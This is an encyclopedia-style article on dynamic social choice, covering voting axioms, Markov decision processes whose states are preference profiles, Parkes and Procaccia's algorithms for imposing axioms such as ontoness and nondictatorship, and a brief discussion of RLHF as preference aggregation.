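# Dynamic social choice: collective decisions when preferences change over time

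## Fixed preferences, changing preferences and repeated decisions

Dynamic social choice studies how a group can make a series of decisions well as its members' preferences change. It is an offshoot of social choice theory, which studies procedures for turning individuals' votes, preferences or judgments into one collective decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered that theory in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. In the classical theory, a rule turns a group's preferences into a result, and the process ends. Real groups vote again, and by then the last decision may have changed what people want. For example, residents who opposed closing a street to cars may come to like it closed.

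In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow took individual values "as data" that the decision process could not alter. He called this the standard view in economics, but noted that Thorstein Veblen, Frank Knight and others had found it unreal. He also saw that if the method of choosing can change what people value, it becomes much harder to know what it means for one method to be better than another. Anyone who builds a dynamic model faces this difficulty, usually when deciding what the model should maximise.

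### Voters, rules and axioms

The standard setting has a fixed set of voters and a fixed set of alternatives. Each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst, and the list of everyone's rankings is a preference profile. A social choice function, or voting rule, picks one winning alternative for each profile. Social choice theorists compare such rules by their axioms, meaning properties that one might demand of a rule. Three voters and four alternatives are enough to show the main ones:

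- Voter 1: x, y, z, w
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, x, z, w

A rule is Pareto optimal if it never picks an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative. Every voter here ranks x above z and w, so such a rule must pick x or y. Unanimity is a weaker property, which requires an alternative to win if every voter ranks it first. It doesn't restrict the choice in this profile, because voter 3 ranks y first, but x would have to win if voter 3 ranked it first too. An alternative is a Condorcet winner if, for each rival, more than half of the voters prefer it to that rival. A Condorcet-consistent rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Here it is x, which beats y by two votes to one and the others by three to none. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and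 C to A.

Anonymity means that only the rankings matter and not who holds them, so voters 1 and 3 could swap rankings without changing the winner. A rule is dictatorial if there is one voter whose favourite wins in every profile, and nondictatorial otherwise. (A win for y here would not make voter 3 a dictator, because voter 3's favourite would have to win in every other profile too.) A rule is onto if every alternative wins in at least one profile, so even w, which has no chance above, must win in some profile. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, treat ontoness and nondictatorship as the bare minimum for a rule, and all commonly studied rules have both properties.

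The Borda count violates two more axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and strategyproofness. With four alternatives, it gives 4 points to a voter's first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. In the profile above, x gets 11 points and y gets 10, so x wins. If voter 3 instead submits the ballot y, z, w, x, the score of x drops to 9, y stays at 10, and y wins. All three ballots still rank x and y in the same order as before, so the change of winner violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how the voters rank those two. If voter 3's real opinion has not changed, the false ballot has also given voter 3 a better result. A rule is strategyproof when no voter can ever gain in this way.

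Arrow proved that, with more than two alternatives, no procedure that turns every possible profile into a collective ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, nondictatorship and the Pareto condition together. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a social choice function accepts every profile and at least three alternatives can win, then either it is dictatorial or voters can manipulate it by casting false ballots.

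One way around Arrow's result is to give the procedure more information than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen studied social welfare functionals, which take a number for each person's welfare under each alternative and return a collective ranking of the alternatives. The utilitarian functional adds up the numbers. Suppose voters 1 and 2 would each be one unit better off with x than with y, while voter 3 would be three units better off with y. The sum then favours y, although most voters prefer x. Adding the numbers makes sense only if one person's gain can be compared with another's, which Arrow denied. If such comparisons are meaningful, some functionals meet the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) extends the utilitarian approach to groups whose preferences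 change.

In Arrow's framework, the "other profiles" in these axioms are preferences that the same people might have had about the same alternatives, not preferences they hold at later dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes them as possible worlds. Arrow wanted a rule to cope with all of them because a group has to adopt its rule before it knows what its members will prefer. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we should expect a new social ordering, but we have no reason to require any particular correspondence between the two changes. In a one-off decision, this dispute is about hypothetical preferences. It becomes practical when profiles follow one another in time, because independence would then require a group to rank x and y today as it did last year, provided nobody has changed their order of those two, even if their other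 preferences have changed.

### Decisions with consequences

The usual mathematical tool for choices that affect later choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over an endless future, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) once for every round of delay.

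For example, a town council might decide each month whether to close the high street to cars for a weekend. There are two states, one in which most residents oppose closing the street and one in which most favour it. While most oppose it, leaving the street open earns a reward of 1 and opinion doesn't change. Closing it earns 0, but with probability ½ residents like the result and most favour closing from the next month on. Once most are in favour, closing the street earns 2, leaving it open earns 0, and opinion no longer changes.

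Let V(s) stand for the most that the council can achieve starting from state s. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

At γ = 0.9, when residents are in favour, the council closes the street every month, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 and so on, or 20 in total. When residents are against, leaving the street open for ever is worth 10. Closing it until opinion turns is worth V, where V = 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × V), so V is about 16.4. The best policy is therefore to close the street against the residents' wishes. At γ = 0.5, leaving it open is worth 2 and closing it is worth about 1.3, so the council should do as the residents ask. The two policies are equally good at γ = ⅔.

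The two cases differ only in the weight on later months. The best decision also depends on the rewards. If the council had set the reward for a wanted closure at 1 instead of 2, closing the street against opposition would not be worthwhile at any discount factor. The argument for overriding the residents therefore rests on a judgment that people who want a closed street and get it are better off than people who want an open street and get it. The council could learn from a vote in either state which option residents prefer, but not how to compare the two states.

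### What can change between two votes

In the example, opinion changed because of the decision, but this is only one of several reasons a second vote can differ from the first. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023), a survey of elections that recur over time, separates preferences that change for outside reasons, such as avoiding meat on Fridays, from preferences that respond to earlier decisions, such as refusing to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row. Much of the work on choosing public projects allows for outside change. For change in response to decisions, the survey cites Parkes and Procaccia, who build a Markov decision process whose states are preference profiles.

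Fixed and changing preferences can be hard to tell apart. A diner who wants a new restaurant each night may have a constant taste for variety, which a modeller could represent either as a changing ranking of restaurants or as a fixed ranking of week-long sequences of restaurants. A fixed ranking is less natural for a resident who comes to like a closed street, though one could still insist that she has only learned what a closed street is like. This literature uses the term "decision-dependent preferences" for preferences that change in response to the collective decision, however one redescribes them.

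People also influence one another's preferences. Models of opinion dynamics describe this influence. In the simplest ones, each person repeatedly moves toward an average of their neighbours' opinions. The basic models do not include voting. Parkes and Procaccia's model does, but a voter's next ranking depends only on their present ranking and the alternative chosen, so neighbours have no direct influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a broader model of changing values to simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant but do not vote. Each person's values change through four separate sources: random exploration, the influence of neighbours, the influence of the assistant, and learning from the surrounding conditions.

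The majority can change without anyone changing their mind, because people join and leave the electorate. Formal research has studied this case least. Arrow's framework assumes a fixed set of voters, and Parkes and Procaccia list arriving and departing voters among their open problems, though some of the research that Elkind and colleagues survey lets voters appear one after another. Tomašev and colleagues simulate a fixed population and accept that their results therefore hold only within a generation.

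Finally, ballots can change while preferences stay fixed. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2020) models a hiring committee that must agree before its budget lapses. Each member first names a favourite. If no candidate has the required majority, members who want to switch ask to do so, one of them is chosen at random to cast a new ballot, and everyone sees the new tally. This repeats until a candidate has enough votes or time runs out, and running out of time is the worst outcome for every member. Members may abandon a favourite who cannot win, but their private rankings never change. Such models are called iterative voting, and Parkes and Procaccia distinguish them from their own because the voters' preferences are fixed.

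Someone who sees only the ballots cannot tell tactical voting from a change in preferences, although the two are clearly distinct in theory. Voter 3's switch from y, x, z, w to y, z, w, x could be either. Anyone who fitted a model of changing preferences to tactical ballots would therefore infer a shift that never took place.

### The fixed profile in AI training

Developers of language models now aggregate preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response they prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this process as a form of voting. The standard account treats each comparison as a draw from a single population preference, the probability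 that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the usual fitting method ranks responses by the probability that a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative, which is the same ranking the Borda count gives. This account effectively treats the population as a preference profile, without specifying when people hold those preferences.

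Tomašev and colleagues make the same observation about RLHF and about direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Both methods train on a snapshot of preferences taken when the developers collected the data. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, think that classical formulations are generally a poor fit for today's adaptive systems. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, worry more specifically that fitting a snapshot may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. They add that a standard that checks only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish respecting users from successfully shaping what they want.

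Repeated retraining involves every kind of change at once. Between rounds, events shift opinion, users talk to each other, some annotators leave and others join, and many of those who remain use the previous model. Preferences can shift even within days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found such shifts among laypeople making hypothetical kidney-allocation decisions, though their choices alone did not show why.

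Collecting fresh comparisons before each round helps a developer a lot when preferences change for outside reasons, but much less when the last model caused the change. A developer who refits to every new batch is like a council that does whatever residents want each month and ignores how its own decisions shape what they will want next. This is not obviously a fault. The far-sighted council did better only by closing a street that people wanted open, and showing that an AI developer should override its users' opinions in the same way takes a further argument.

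## A Markov decision process whose states are preference profiles

In Parkes and Procaccia's model, the state records how every voter ranks every alternative, whereas the council in the street example tracked only whether most residents favoured closing. Their running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group that had more than five million members and a handful of staff when they wrote. MoveOn repeatedly picks a cause and campaigns on it. Each campaign is likely to change how members rank the causes, and so what they want the group to do next. Parkes and Procaccia looked for a way to plan the whole series of choices while still meeting the standards people expect of a voting rule.

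### The parts of the model

A social choice MDP has n voters and m alternatives. Its states are preference profiles, so each state gives every voter's ranking. Its actions are the alternatives, and to take an action is to declare that alternative the winner of the round. Each voter i also has a transition model Pᵢ, which gives the probability that the voter will hold a particular ranking in the next round, given the voter's present ranking and the winner. If sᵢ stands for voter i's ranking in profile s, the probability of moving from profile s to profile s′ when a wins is the product of the voters' own probabilities:

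P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | s₁, a) × P₂(s′₂ | s₂, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, a)

The last part is a reward function R(s, a), which the designer chooses.

The state contains only preferences, so the model cannot represent other effects of a decision, such as a campaign using up the budget or a council digging up the road. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) also models social decisions as an MDP, and describes this choice of states as a significant difference from its own setting.

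Using preference profiles as states links the model to voting theory. A policy assigns an alternative to each profile, which makes it the same mathematical object as a social choice function. Parkes and Procaccia's paper depends on this equivalence, which lets them require Pareto optimality or nondictatorship of a plan for an endless series of decisions. Kulkarni and Neth note the same correspondence in a version of the model with numerical utilities, but they impose their axioms on the reward function instead of the policy.

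The match holds only for policies that are deterministic and stationary. A deterministic policy never chooses at random, and a stationary one makes the same choice whenever the same profile comes up, regardless of what happened before. Neither restriction reduces the reward the designer can achieve, since an MDP of this kind always has an optimal policy that satisfies both. But they exclude some attractive procedures. A group that lets its members take turns, or favours those who lost last time, is not using a stationary policy on preference profiles.

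### Three voters and two alternatives

Parkes and Procaccia illustrate the model with three voters and the alternatives x and y. With two alternatives a ranking amounts to a first choice, so xyx means that voters 1 and 3 prefer x and voter 2 prefers y. Voters 1 and 2 share one transition model: when x wins, each of them switches to the other alternative for certain. Voter 3 has a different one. If voter 3 prefers y when x wins, there is a probability of ½ that voter 3 comes round to x, and if voter 3 already prefers x, nothing changes. Voters 1 and 2 behave oddly, but they make the arithmetic easy. From xxy, for instance, the probability of moving to yyx is 1 × 1 × ½. The eight profiles develop as follows when x wins:

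| Profile now | Profile in the next round |
|---|---|
| xxx | yyx |
| yyx | xxx |
| xxy | yyx or yyy, with probability ½ each |
| yyy | xxx or xxy, with probability ½ each |
| xyx | yxx |
| yxx | xyx |
| xyy | yxx or yxy, with probability ½ each |
| yxy | xyx or xyy, with probability ½ each |

A policy picks x or y for each of the eight profiles, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies. These are all the voting rules for three voters and two alternatives, such as majority rule and "voter 3 decides".

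In this example, profiles xxy and xyx both have two votes for x and one for y, and differ only in who dissents, so an anonymous rule must treat them alike. But if x wins at xxy, a majority will prefer y in the next round, while if x wins at xyx, a majority will still prefer x. A planner who cares about later rounds may therefore have reason to choose differently in the two cases.

### Grouping voters by type

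Eight profiles are easy to list, but the number grows very quickly. With m alternatives there are m! possible rankings, so n voters can form (m!)ⁿ profiles. Three alternatives and ten voters give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 profiles. An algorithm that worked through the profiles one at a time would be useless even for groups far smaller than MoveOn.

Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number of states by sorting voters into types. Two voters are of the same type if they have the same transition model, as voters 1 and 2 do above. MoveOn's staff, for example, might approximate types by asking members about themselves and grouping them as "moderate" or "progressive". The planner then needs to know only how many members of each type hold each ranking. In the three-voter example, xyx and yxx merge into one class and xyy and yxy into another, so the eight profiles become six classes.

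Two profiles can be safely merged if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same total probability of moving from either one to any given class. The profiles xyy and yxy meet the second condition when x wins, because they lead with probability ½ to yxx and xyx respectively, which are in the same class. The second condition holds in general because swapping two voters of the same type only reorders the factors in the product. To meet the first condition, Parkes and Procaccia require the reward function to be anonymous, meaning that it doesn't depend on who holds which ranking. Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, had shown that when both conditions hold, some optimal policy makes the same choice throughout each class. The planner can therefore treat each class as a single state and solve the smaller problem.

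If all ten voters in the larger example are of one type, a class is a way of distributing ten voters over six rankings, and there are 3,003 of these. Two types of five voters each leave 252 × 252 = 63,504 classes. If every voter is a type of their own, there is no reduction at all. With a single type the numbers are:

| Alternatives | Voters | Profiles | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
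| 3 | 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 3 | 100 | about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 96,560,646 |
| 4 | 10 | about 6.3 × 10¹³ | 92,561,040 |

More generally, suppose there are k types. A class is a list of k × m! counts, one for each combination of type and ranking. Each count lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^(k × m!) classes. This bound is loose (it gives 1,771,561 where the true number is 3,003), but its exponent does not depend on n. Standard methods solve an MDP in time polynomial in its numbers of states and actions. Parkes and Procaccia therefore conclude that, for fixed numbers of alternatives and types, a planner can compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of voters. The same method works when the policy must also obey certain voting axioms.

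The exponent in this polynomial can be large. Parkes and Procaccia argue that their assumptions suit MoveOn, which has millions of members but usually few causes to choose from. With two causes and one type, five million members produce about five million classes, which a computer can handle, but with three causes they produce about 2.6 × 10³¹, which is far too many. MoveOn could use rounded percentages of its members instead of exact counts, but the theorem does not cover this.

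### What the designer rewards

Classical social choice theorists judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies and usually have no separate quantity to maximise. A social choice MDP requires such a quantity, and Parkes and Procaccia suggest two.

One possible reward function gives the designer 1 whenever their favourite alternative wins and 0 otherwise. Without constraints, the designer would pick the favourite every time and ignore the voters, so this reward function is interesting only when axioms restrict the choice. The designer then has a reason to steer opinion toward profiles in which the axioms allow the favourite to win. Parkes and Procaccia mention a recommendation system whose owner wants to promote a particular product but has to respect users' ratings.

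The other reward function is based on consensus. The designer receives 1 when the policy picks a Condorcet winner and 0 otherwise. This suits an advocacy group, because a campaign has more force when most members support it. In the three-voter example there is always a Condorcet winner, so majority rule yields 1 in every round and no policy can do better. With three alternatives, majority preferences can form a cycle, leaving no Condorcet winner. Every choice then yields 0 in that round, and the best choice is the one that leads to the most valuable later profiles.

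Parkes and Procaccia also mention unanimity as a stronger form of consensus, and under this criterion majority rule may no longer be optimal. Suppose the designer receives a reward of 1 only if the winner is everyone's first choice, a win for y changes nobody's ranking, and the discount factor is 0.9. At yyx, choosing y earns nothing and leaves the profile unchanged, so repeating that choice never earns anything. Choosing x also earns nothing at first, but it moves the group to xxx, where x earns 1 and returns the group to yyx. If x always wins, the designer receives a reward every second round, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. The optimal policy therefore picks x at yyx, although two of the three voters prefer y. Those two voters get the alternative they prefer only every second round.

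### Testing the assumptions

Under the Markov property, a voter's next ranking depends only on the present ranking and the winner. The model therefore cannot represent a member who keeps ranking an environmental campaign first and would gladly back it twice, but would tire of it the third time. Parkes and Procaccia reply that the assumption is technically harmless, because a modeller can enlarge the state to include a bounded history. They acknowledge that policies would then no longer be social choice functions, since the same ballots could produce different winners after different histories, and that the classical axioms would need adapting. Enlarging the state therefore gives up the link to voting theory that made the model attractive. Boutilier and Procaccia, who build on the model in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (2012), also call the restriction to policies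 without memory crucial.

Parkes and Procaccia assume that voters change their preferences independently, but they don't defend the assumption. Boutilier and Procaccia offer an interpretation in which each voter sees the winner and privately revises their beliefs about how good the alternatives are. Opinions can still move together in this model, because everyone responds to the same winner. But once the winner is known, one voter's change of mind doesn't help predict another's.

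Whether voters change their minds independently matters a great deal in a large group. Take 1,000 voters like voter 3, all of whom prefer y when x wins. If they change their minds independently, about 500 will switch to x, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. If they all follow one another, either all 1,000 will switch or none will, with equal probability. The average is the same in both cases, but a planner who assumes independence would treat a very uncertain outcome as nearly certain. Some forms of influence between voters would fit the computational method, which needs only that swapping voters of the same type makes no difference. For example, each voter could respond to the overall share who favour x. Influence between particular friends would break this symmetry, and models of opinion change in networks cover that case.

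The assumption of a fixed set of voters is easier to defend. In a scientific collaboration the participants may stay the same, and Parkes and Procaccia argue that in a group as large as MoveOn, the proportions of the types remain similar as people come and go. A modeller can build this turnover into the transition model by treating a departing moderate and the moderate who replaces them as one voter whose ranking has changed. The defence fails if decisions affect who belongs to the group. For example, a radical campaign that drives moderates away and attracts progressives changes the proportions.

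Parkes and Procaccia admit that fixing the alternatives "has more bite". They respond by grouping particular options into lasting categories. The environment and human rights remain political issues for decades while the candidates who champion them change. Debian, an open-source software project that votes on its features, could sort proposals under headings such as efficiency and user interface. But this grouping hides some of what voters care about. If a member ranks the environment first until she sees this month's environmental campaign, the model would record a change in her preferences even though only the proposal had changed.

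In other models, the alternatives change too. *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* (Mukherjee, 2026) models voters and candidates as positions in a policy space. After each election, voters shift toward the winner, while candidates shift toward the average position of their supporters and away from nearby rivals. The voting rule therefore influences both what voters want and what candidates offer in the next election. A model with a fixed list of alternatives cannot represent the second effect.

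The most demanding assumption is that the planner knows the transition models. With three alternatives, each type requires 90 probabilities, because each combination of the three possible winners and six current rankings needs five numbers to fix the chances of the six possible next rankings. With four alternatives, each type requires 2,208. Parkes and Procaccia suggest that in a recommendation system a user might only move the recommended product up or down, which would cut the 90 to 36. They leave the estimation to machine learning, marketing research or psychology, and argue that even a rough division into a few types would improve on what organisations like MoveOn do now. Boutilier and Procaccia are less hopeful, writing that the transition models may be "difficult, or even impossible" to obtain.

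A planner who acts on a wrong model can do worse than one who never looks ahead, so the claim that a rough model beats none is doubtful. For example, if the residents who oppose closing the street can never be won over, the far-sighted council's policy earns 0 every month forever, while leaving the street open would have been worth 10.

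## Imposing voting axioms on a long-run policy

A policy for a social choice MDP is a voting rule, but the policy that earns the most reward can be a poor voting rule. The Bellman equation contains rewards, probabilities and a discount factor, but no voting axioms. In the three-voter example with a reward for unanimity, the best policy violates Condorcet consistency by picking x at yyx. Imposing that axiom would require picking y there forever, and the value of starting at yyx would drop from about 4.7 to 0. Imposing the unanimity axiom would not lower any value, because the best policy already picks x at xxx and y at yyy.

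Parkes and Procaccia think some axioms are worth imposing even if they reduce the policy's reward. MoveOn's members would be outraged, they argue, if the organisation ever backed one cause when every member preferred another. (Kulkarni and Neth reject this use of Pareto optimality when the aim is long-run welfare.) Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a given axiom. How hard it is to find depends mainly on whether one can check the axiom in each profile separately.

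### Axioms that restrict each profile separately

An axiom is local if it specifies which alternatives are permitted in each profile, regardless of what the policy does in other profiles. Pareto optimality, unanimity and Condorcet consistency are local. The last two each determine the winner in some profiles and permit every alternative in the rest.

The designer imposes a local axiom by setting the reward for every forbidden pair of profile and alternative to minus infinity. A large finite penalty also works. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 10 is enough, because all later rewards together are worth at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The result is an ordinary MDP, so some policy is best from every starting profile. The three axioms don't depend on which voter holds which ranking, so the designer can still group voters by type, and the computation remains polynomial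 in the number of voters.

A designer can impose several local axioms at once by permitting only the alternatives that satisfy all of them, provided at least one does. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, call a profile with no acceptable decision an impasse. Pareto optimality and Condorcet consistency never produce one together, because voters cannot all rank a Condorcet winner below the same rival. A stricter rule requiring that the winner never lose a majority vote against a rival would produce an impasse whenever majority preferences form a cycle.

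### Axioms that link profiles

Ontoness, nondictatorship and monotonicity are nonlocal, since whether a choice is acceptable in one profile depends on the choices in others. Under ontoness, y has to win at xxx only if it wins at no other profile. Under nondictatorship, a voter's favourite has to lose in a given profile only if that voter's favourite wins in all the others. Monotonicity requires that if x wins in one profile, it also wins in any profile that differs only in that some voters rank x higher.

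In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) classify axioms by how many observations it takes to show a violation. One observed choice can show that a rule violates Pareto optimality. Showing a violation of neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat all alternatives alike, takes two. Showing that a rule is a dictatorship would require observing its choice in every profile.

With a nonlocal axiom, there may be no policy that is best from every starting profile. Parkes and Procaccia demonstrate this with a designer who earns 1 whenever x wins, in a group whose next profile is completely random regardless of the decision. Take three voters, two alternatives and a discount factor of 0.9. Ontoness requires y to win in at least one of the eight profiles. Whichever profile the designer chooses for this exception, it will come up in an eighth of later rounds on average. If it is also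 the starting profile, the designer loses the first reward as well, and the policy is worth 7.875 instead of 8.875. The designer will therefore choose any profile except the starting one.

The same problem occurs in constrained MDPs, in which a planner maximises reward within limits on, say, total energy use. Tercan and Ozay (2025) explain in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that is optimal for one starting point may not be optimal for another, and may stop being optimal along the way. Chong (2011) discusses an example of this by Haviv in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. Ontoness can have the same effect on the designer who wants x. When the exceptional profile comes up, the designer will wish the exception were elsewhere. Parkes and Procaccia settle for the policy that is best from a known starting profile. MoveOn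 could find that profile by asking its members.

### Searching for onto and nondictatorial policies

Suppose a designer wants to force y to win at xyx but not at yxx. In the three-voter example, the reduced MDP treats these profiles as a single state, so it cannot restrict only one of them. Parkes and Procaccia's Carve-Out procedure solves this by splitting each type into groups whose members hold the same ranking in the chosen profile. At xyx, voter 1 prefers x and voter 2 prefers y, so the procedure separates them and xyx becomes its own state. This works in general because everyone in a group has the same ranking in the chosen profile, so any other profile changes the counts for at least one group.

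Each split makes the problem larger. With ten voters of one type and three alternatives, separating out a profile in which half the voters have one ranking and half have another raises the number of classes from 3,003 to 63,504.

To find the best onto policy, the algorithm reserves one profile for each alternative and forces that alternative to win there. For the first alternative, it tries one profile from every class. Setting that profile apart creates new classes, and the algorithm tries one profile from each of them for the second alternative, and so on for the remaining alternatives. It solves the restricted MDP for each combination of reserved profiles and keeps the best result. One profile per class is enough, because profiles in the same class differ only in which voters of a group hold which rankings, and relabelling those voters changes neither rewards nor probabilities.

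The running time is polynomial in the number of voters, but the guarantee is very weak. With three alternatives and one type, three rounds of carving produce up to 6³ = 216 groups, and the general bound on the number of classes is (n + 1)¹²⁹⁶.

Nondictatorship requires the algorithm to rule out every voter as a dictator. Using a separate profile for each voter could leave every voter in a group of one. Parkes and Procaccia avoid this by showing that if a policy treats voters of the same type alike, only a voter who is the sole member of a type can be a dictator. Suppose Ann and Ben are of the same type and Ann is a dictator. Take a profile in which their favourites differ, and swap their rankings. Ann's favourite has changed, so the winner must change too. But the policy makes the same choice in both profiles because it treats Ann and Ben alike, which is a contradiction.

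The algorithm uses this fact to rule out possible dictators a whole type at a time. It considers a profile in which all members of one type hold the same ranking with x at the top, and everyone else holds the same ranking with y at the top. If y wins, no member of the type is a dictator. If x wins, nobody outside the type is a dictator, and if a third alternative wins, there is no dictator at all. The algorithm explores each of these cases. It does not need Carve-Out here, because voters of the same type already agree in this profile. Eventually at most one type is left. If that type has two or more members, it cannot contain a dictator. If it has only one, the algorithm tries one profile from each class, carves it out and forbids that voter's favourite there. Parkes and Procaccia leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists for monotonicity and other nonlocal axioms.

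### A stubborn voter

A dictator can emerge even in a small example with two voters and two alternatives. Voter 1 comes to prefer whatever the group chooses, while voter 2's preferences never change. The reward is the number of voters who rank the winner first, so it treats the voters alike. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose voter 1 prefers x and voter 2 prefers y (profile xy). Choosing x satisfies one voter and changes neither preference, so repeating it for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Choosing y also satisfies one voter at first, but voter 1 then comes to prefer y, and y satisfies both voters from then on. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. At yx, choosing x is better for the same reason. When the voters agree, choosing their shared favourite is worth 20. The optimal policy therefore picks voter 2's favourite in all four profiles, which makes voter 2 a dictator. The reward function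 doesn't favour voter 2, but only voter 1's preference can change, so the total reward is higher when voter 1 comes to agree with voter 2.

A designer who requires nondictatorship, and knows that the process starts at xy, can meet the requirement without losing any reward. Voter 2 will always prefer y, so the profile yx will never occur. The designer changes the choice there from x to y:

| Profile | Dictatorship of voter 2 | Value | Changed policy | Value |
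|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | x | 20 | x | 20 |
| yy | y | 20 | y | 20 |
| xy | y | 19 | y | 19 |
| yx | x | 19 | y | 10 |

Voter 2's favourite now loses at yx and voter 1's favourite loses at xy, so neither voter is a dictator. But starting from xy, y still wins every round.

In larger groups, nondictatorship can hold without any such adjustment and still offer little protection. Suppose three voters initially prefer x but come to prefer whatever wins, while two others prefer y and never change. Choosing y is worth 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47, and choosing x forever is worth only 30. The optimal policy chooses what the two stubborn voters prefer whenever they agree. Neither is a dictator, because one must lose whenever they disagree. Condorcet consistency would protect the majority here but reduce the total value by 17.

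### Profiles that never occur

Under the changed policy in the table, y wins unless both voters prefer x. This rule is anonymous, onto, nondictatorial, unanimous, Condorcet-consistent, monotonic and even strategyproof. Of the axioms discussed so far, it violates only neutrality, because it favours y. Requiring neutrality would rule out this policy, but a neutral rule that picks y at xy must pick x at yx, which restores the dictatorship. No rule for two voters and two alternatives can be both neutral and anonymous. Swapping the voters at xy has the same effect as swapping the alternatives, so anonymity requires the winner to stay the same and neutrality requires it to change.

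Parkes and Procaccia acknowledge that a policy can count as nondictatorial even if one voter gets their favourite in every reachable profile. As Tercan and Ozay note, a planner can choose arbitrarily in states that the process cannot reach. The axioms still provide guarantees about hypothetical cases. Ontoness ensures that x would have won under some other preferences, and anonymity ensures that voter 1 would have got y if the two voters had started with each other's rankings. Such guarantees matter when a group adopts its rule without knowing future preferences, as Arrow assumed. In Parkes and Procaccia's method, however, the designer computes the policy after learning the starting profile, and can put the exceptions in profiles that will never be reached.

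If the designer had to choose a policy before learning which of the four profiles came first, and all four were equally likely, requiring nondictatorship would lower the best average value from 19.5, under the dictatorship, to 17.25. The policy with the exception would also do worse than the dictatorship if voter 2 switched favourites with probability 1 in 100 each round. Starting from xy, its value would be about 18.2, compared with 18.9 for the dictatorship.

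A more direct repair is to apply the axioms only to profiles that the policy can reach from its starting point. This weakens anonymity and monotonicity, which compare pairs of profiles, because there are fewer pairs to compare. In the stubborn-voter example, anonymity would no longer restrict the policy, because xy and yx never both occur. Ontoness and nondictatorship become stronger, because they require certain profiles to exist, and those profiles must now be reachable.

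In this example the axioms become far too strong. If the policy picks x at xy, the profile never changes and voter 1 always wins. If it picks y at both xy and yy, voter 2 always wins. The only other option is to pick y at xy and x at yy. Voter 1 follows each decision, so the group alternates between the two profiles and every second round chooses x when neither voter wants it. The value falls from 19 to about 5.3. Parkes and Procaccia leave open how to compute an optimal policy that is nondictatorial over reachable profiles, but the example suggests that one might not want to use such a policy.

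One problem is that agreement is hard to distinguish from dictatorship when there are few profiles to compare. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, study collective rankings based on a single profile. If all voters have the same preferences and the rule respects unanimous preferences, every voter is by definition a dictator, though an innocuous one. Feldman and Serrano exclude such cases by assuming that voters' preferences are sufficiently diverse. A designer could similarly ignore rounds in which everyone agrees, but starting from xy, that leaves at most one profile, and whoever wins there would count as a dictator.

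One could instead ask whether the losing voters had any influence. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) studies rules that produce a collective ranking. It defines a profile as dictatorial if the result matches some voter's ranking and no voter with a different ranking could change it alone. With at least three alternatives, a rule is dictatorial exactly when all its profiles are. A designer might therefore require that some of the profiles reached be nondictatorial. This test is useless with two alternatives, because majority rule would fail it. An outvoted voter can only switch to the winning side, which never changes the result, so every profile would count as dictatorial.

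It may be better to treat dictatorship as a matter of degree. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, prove a result about voting rules that are "far from being a dictatorship", rather than all rules that are not strictly dictatorial. A designer of a long-run policy could limit how often one voter is expected to prevail in disagreements. But limits on expected totals often call for random choices. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best constrained policy nearly always has to randomise.

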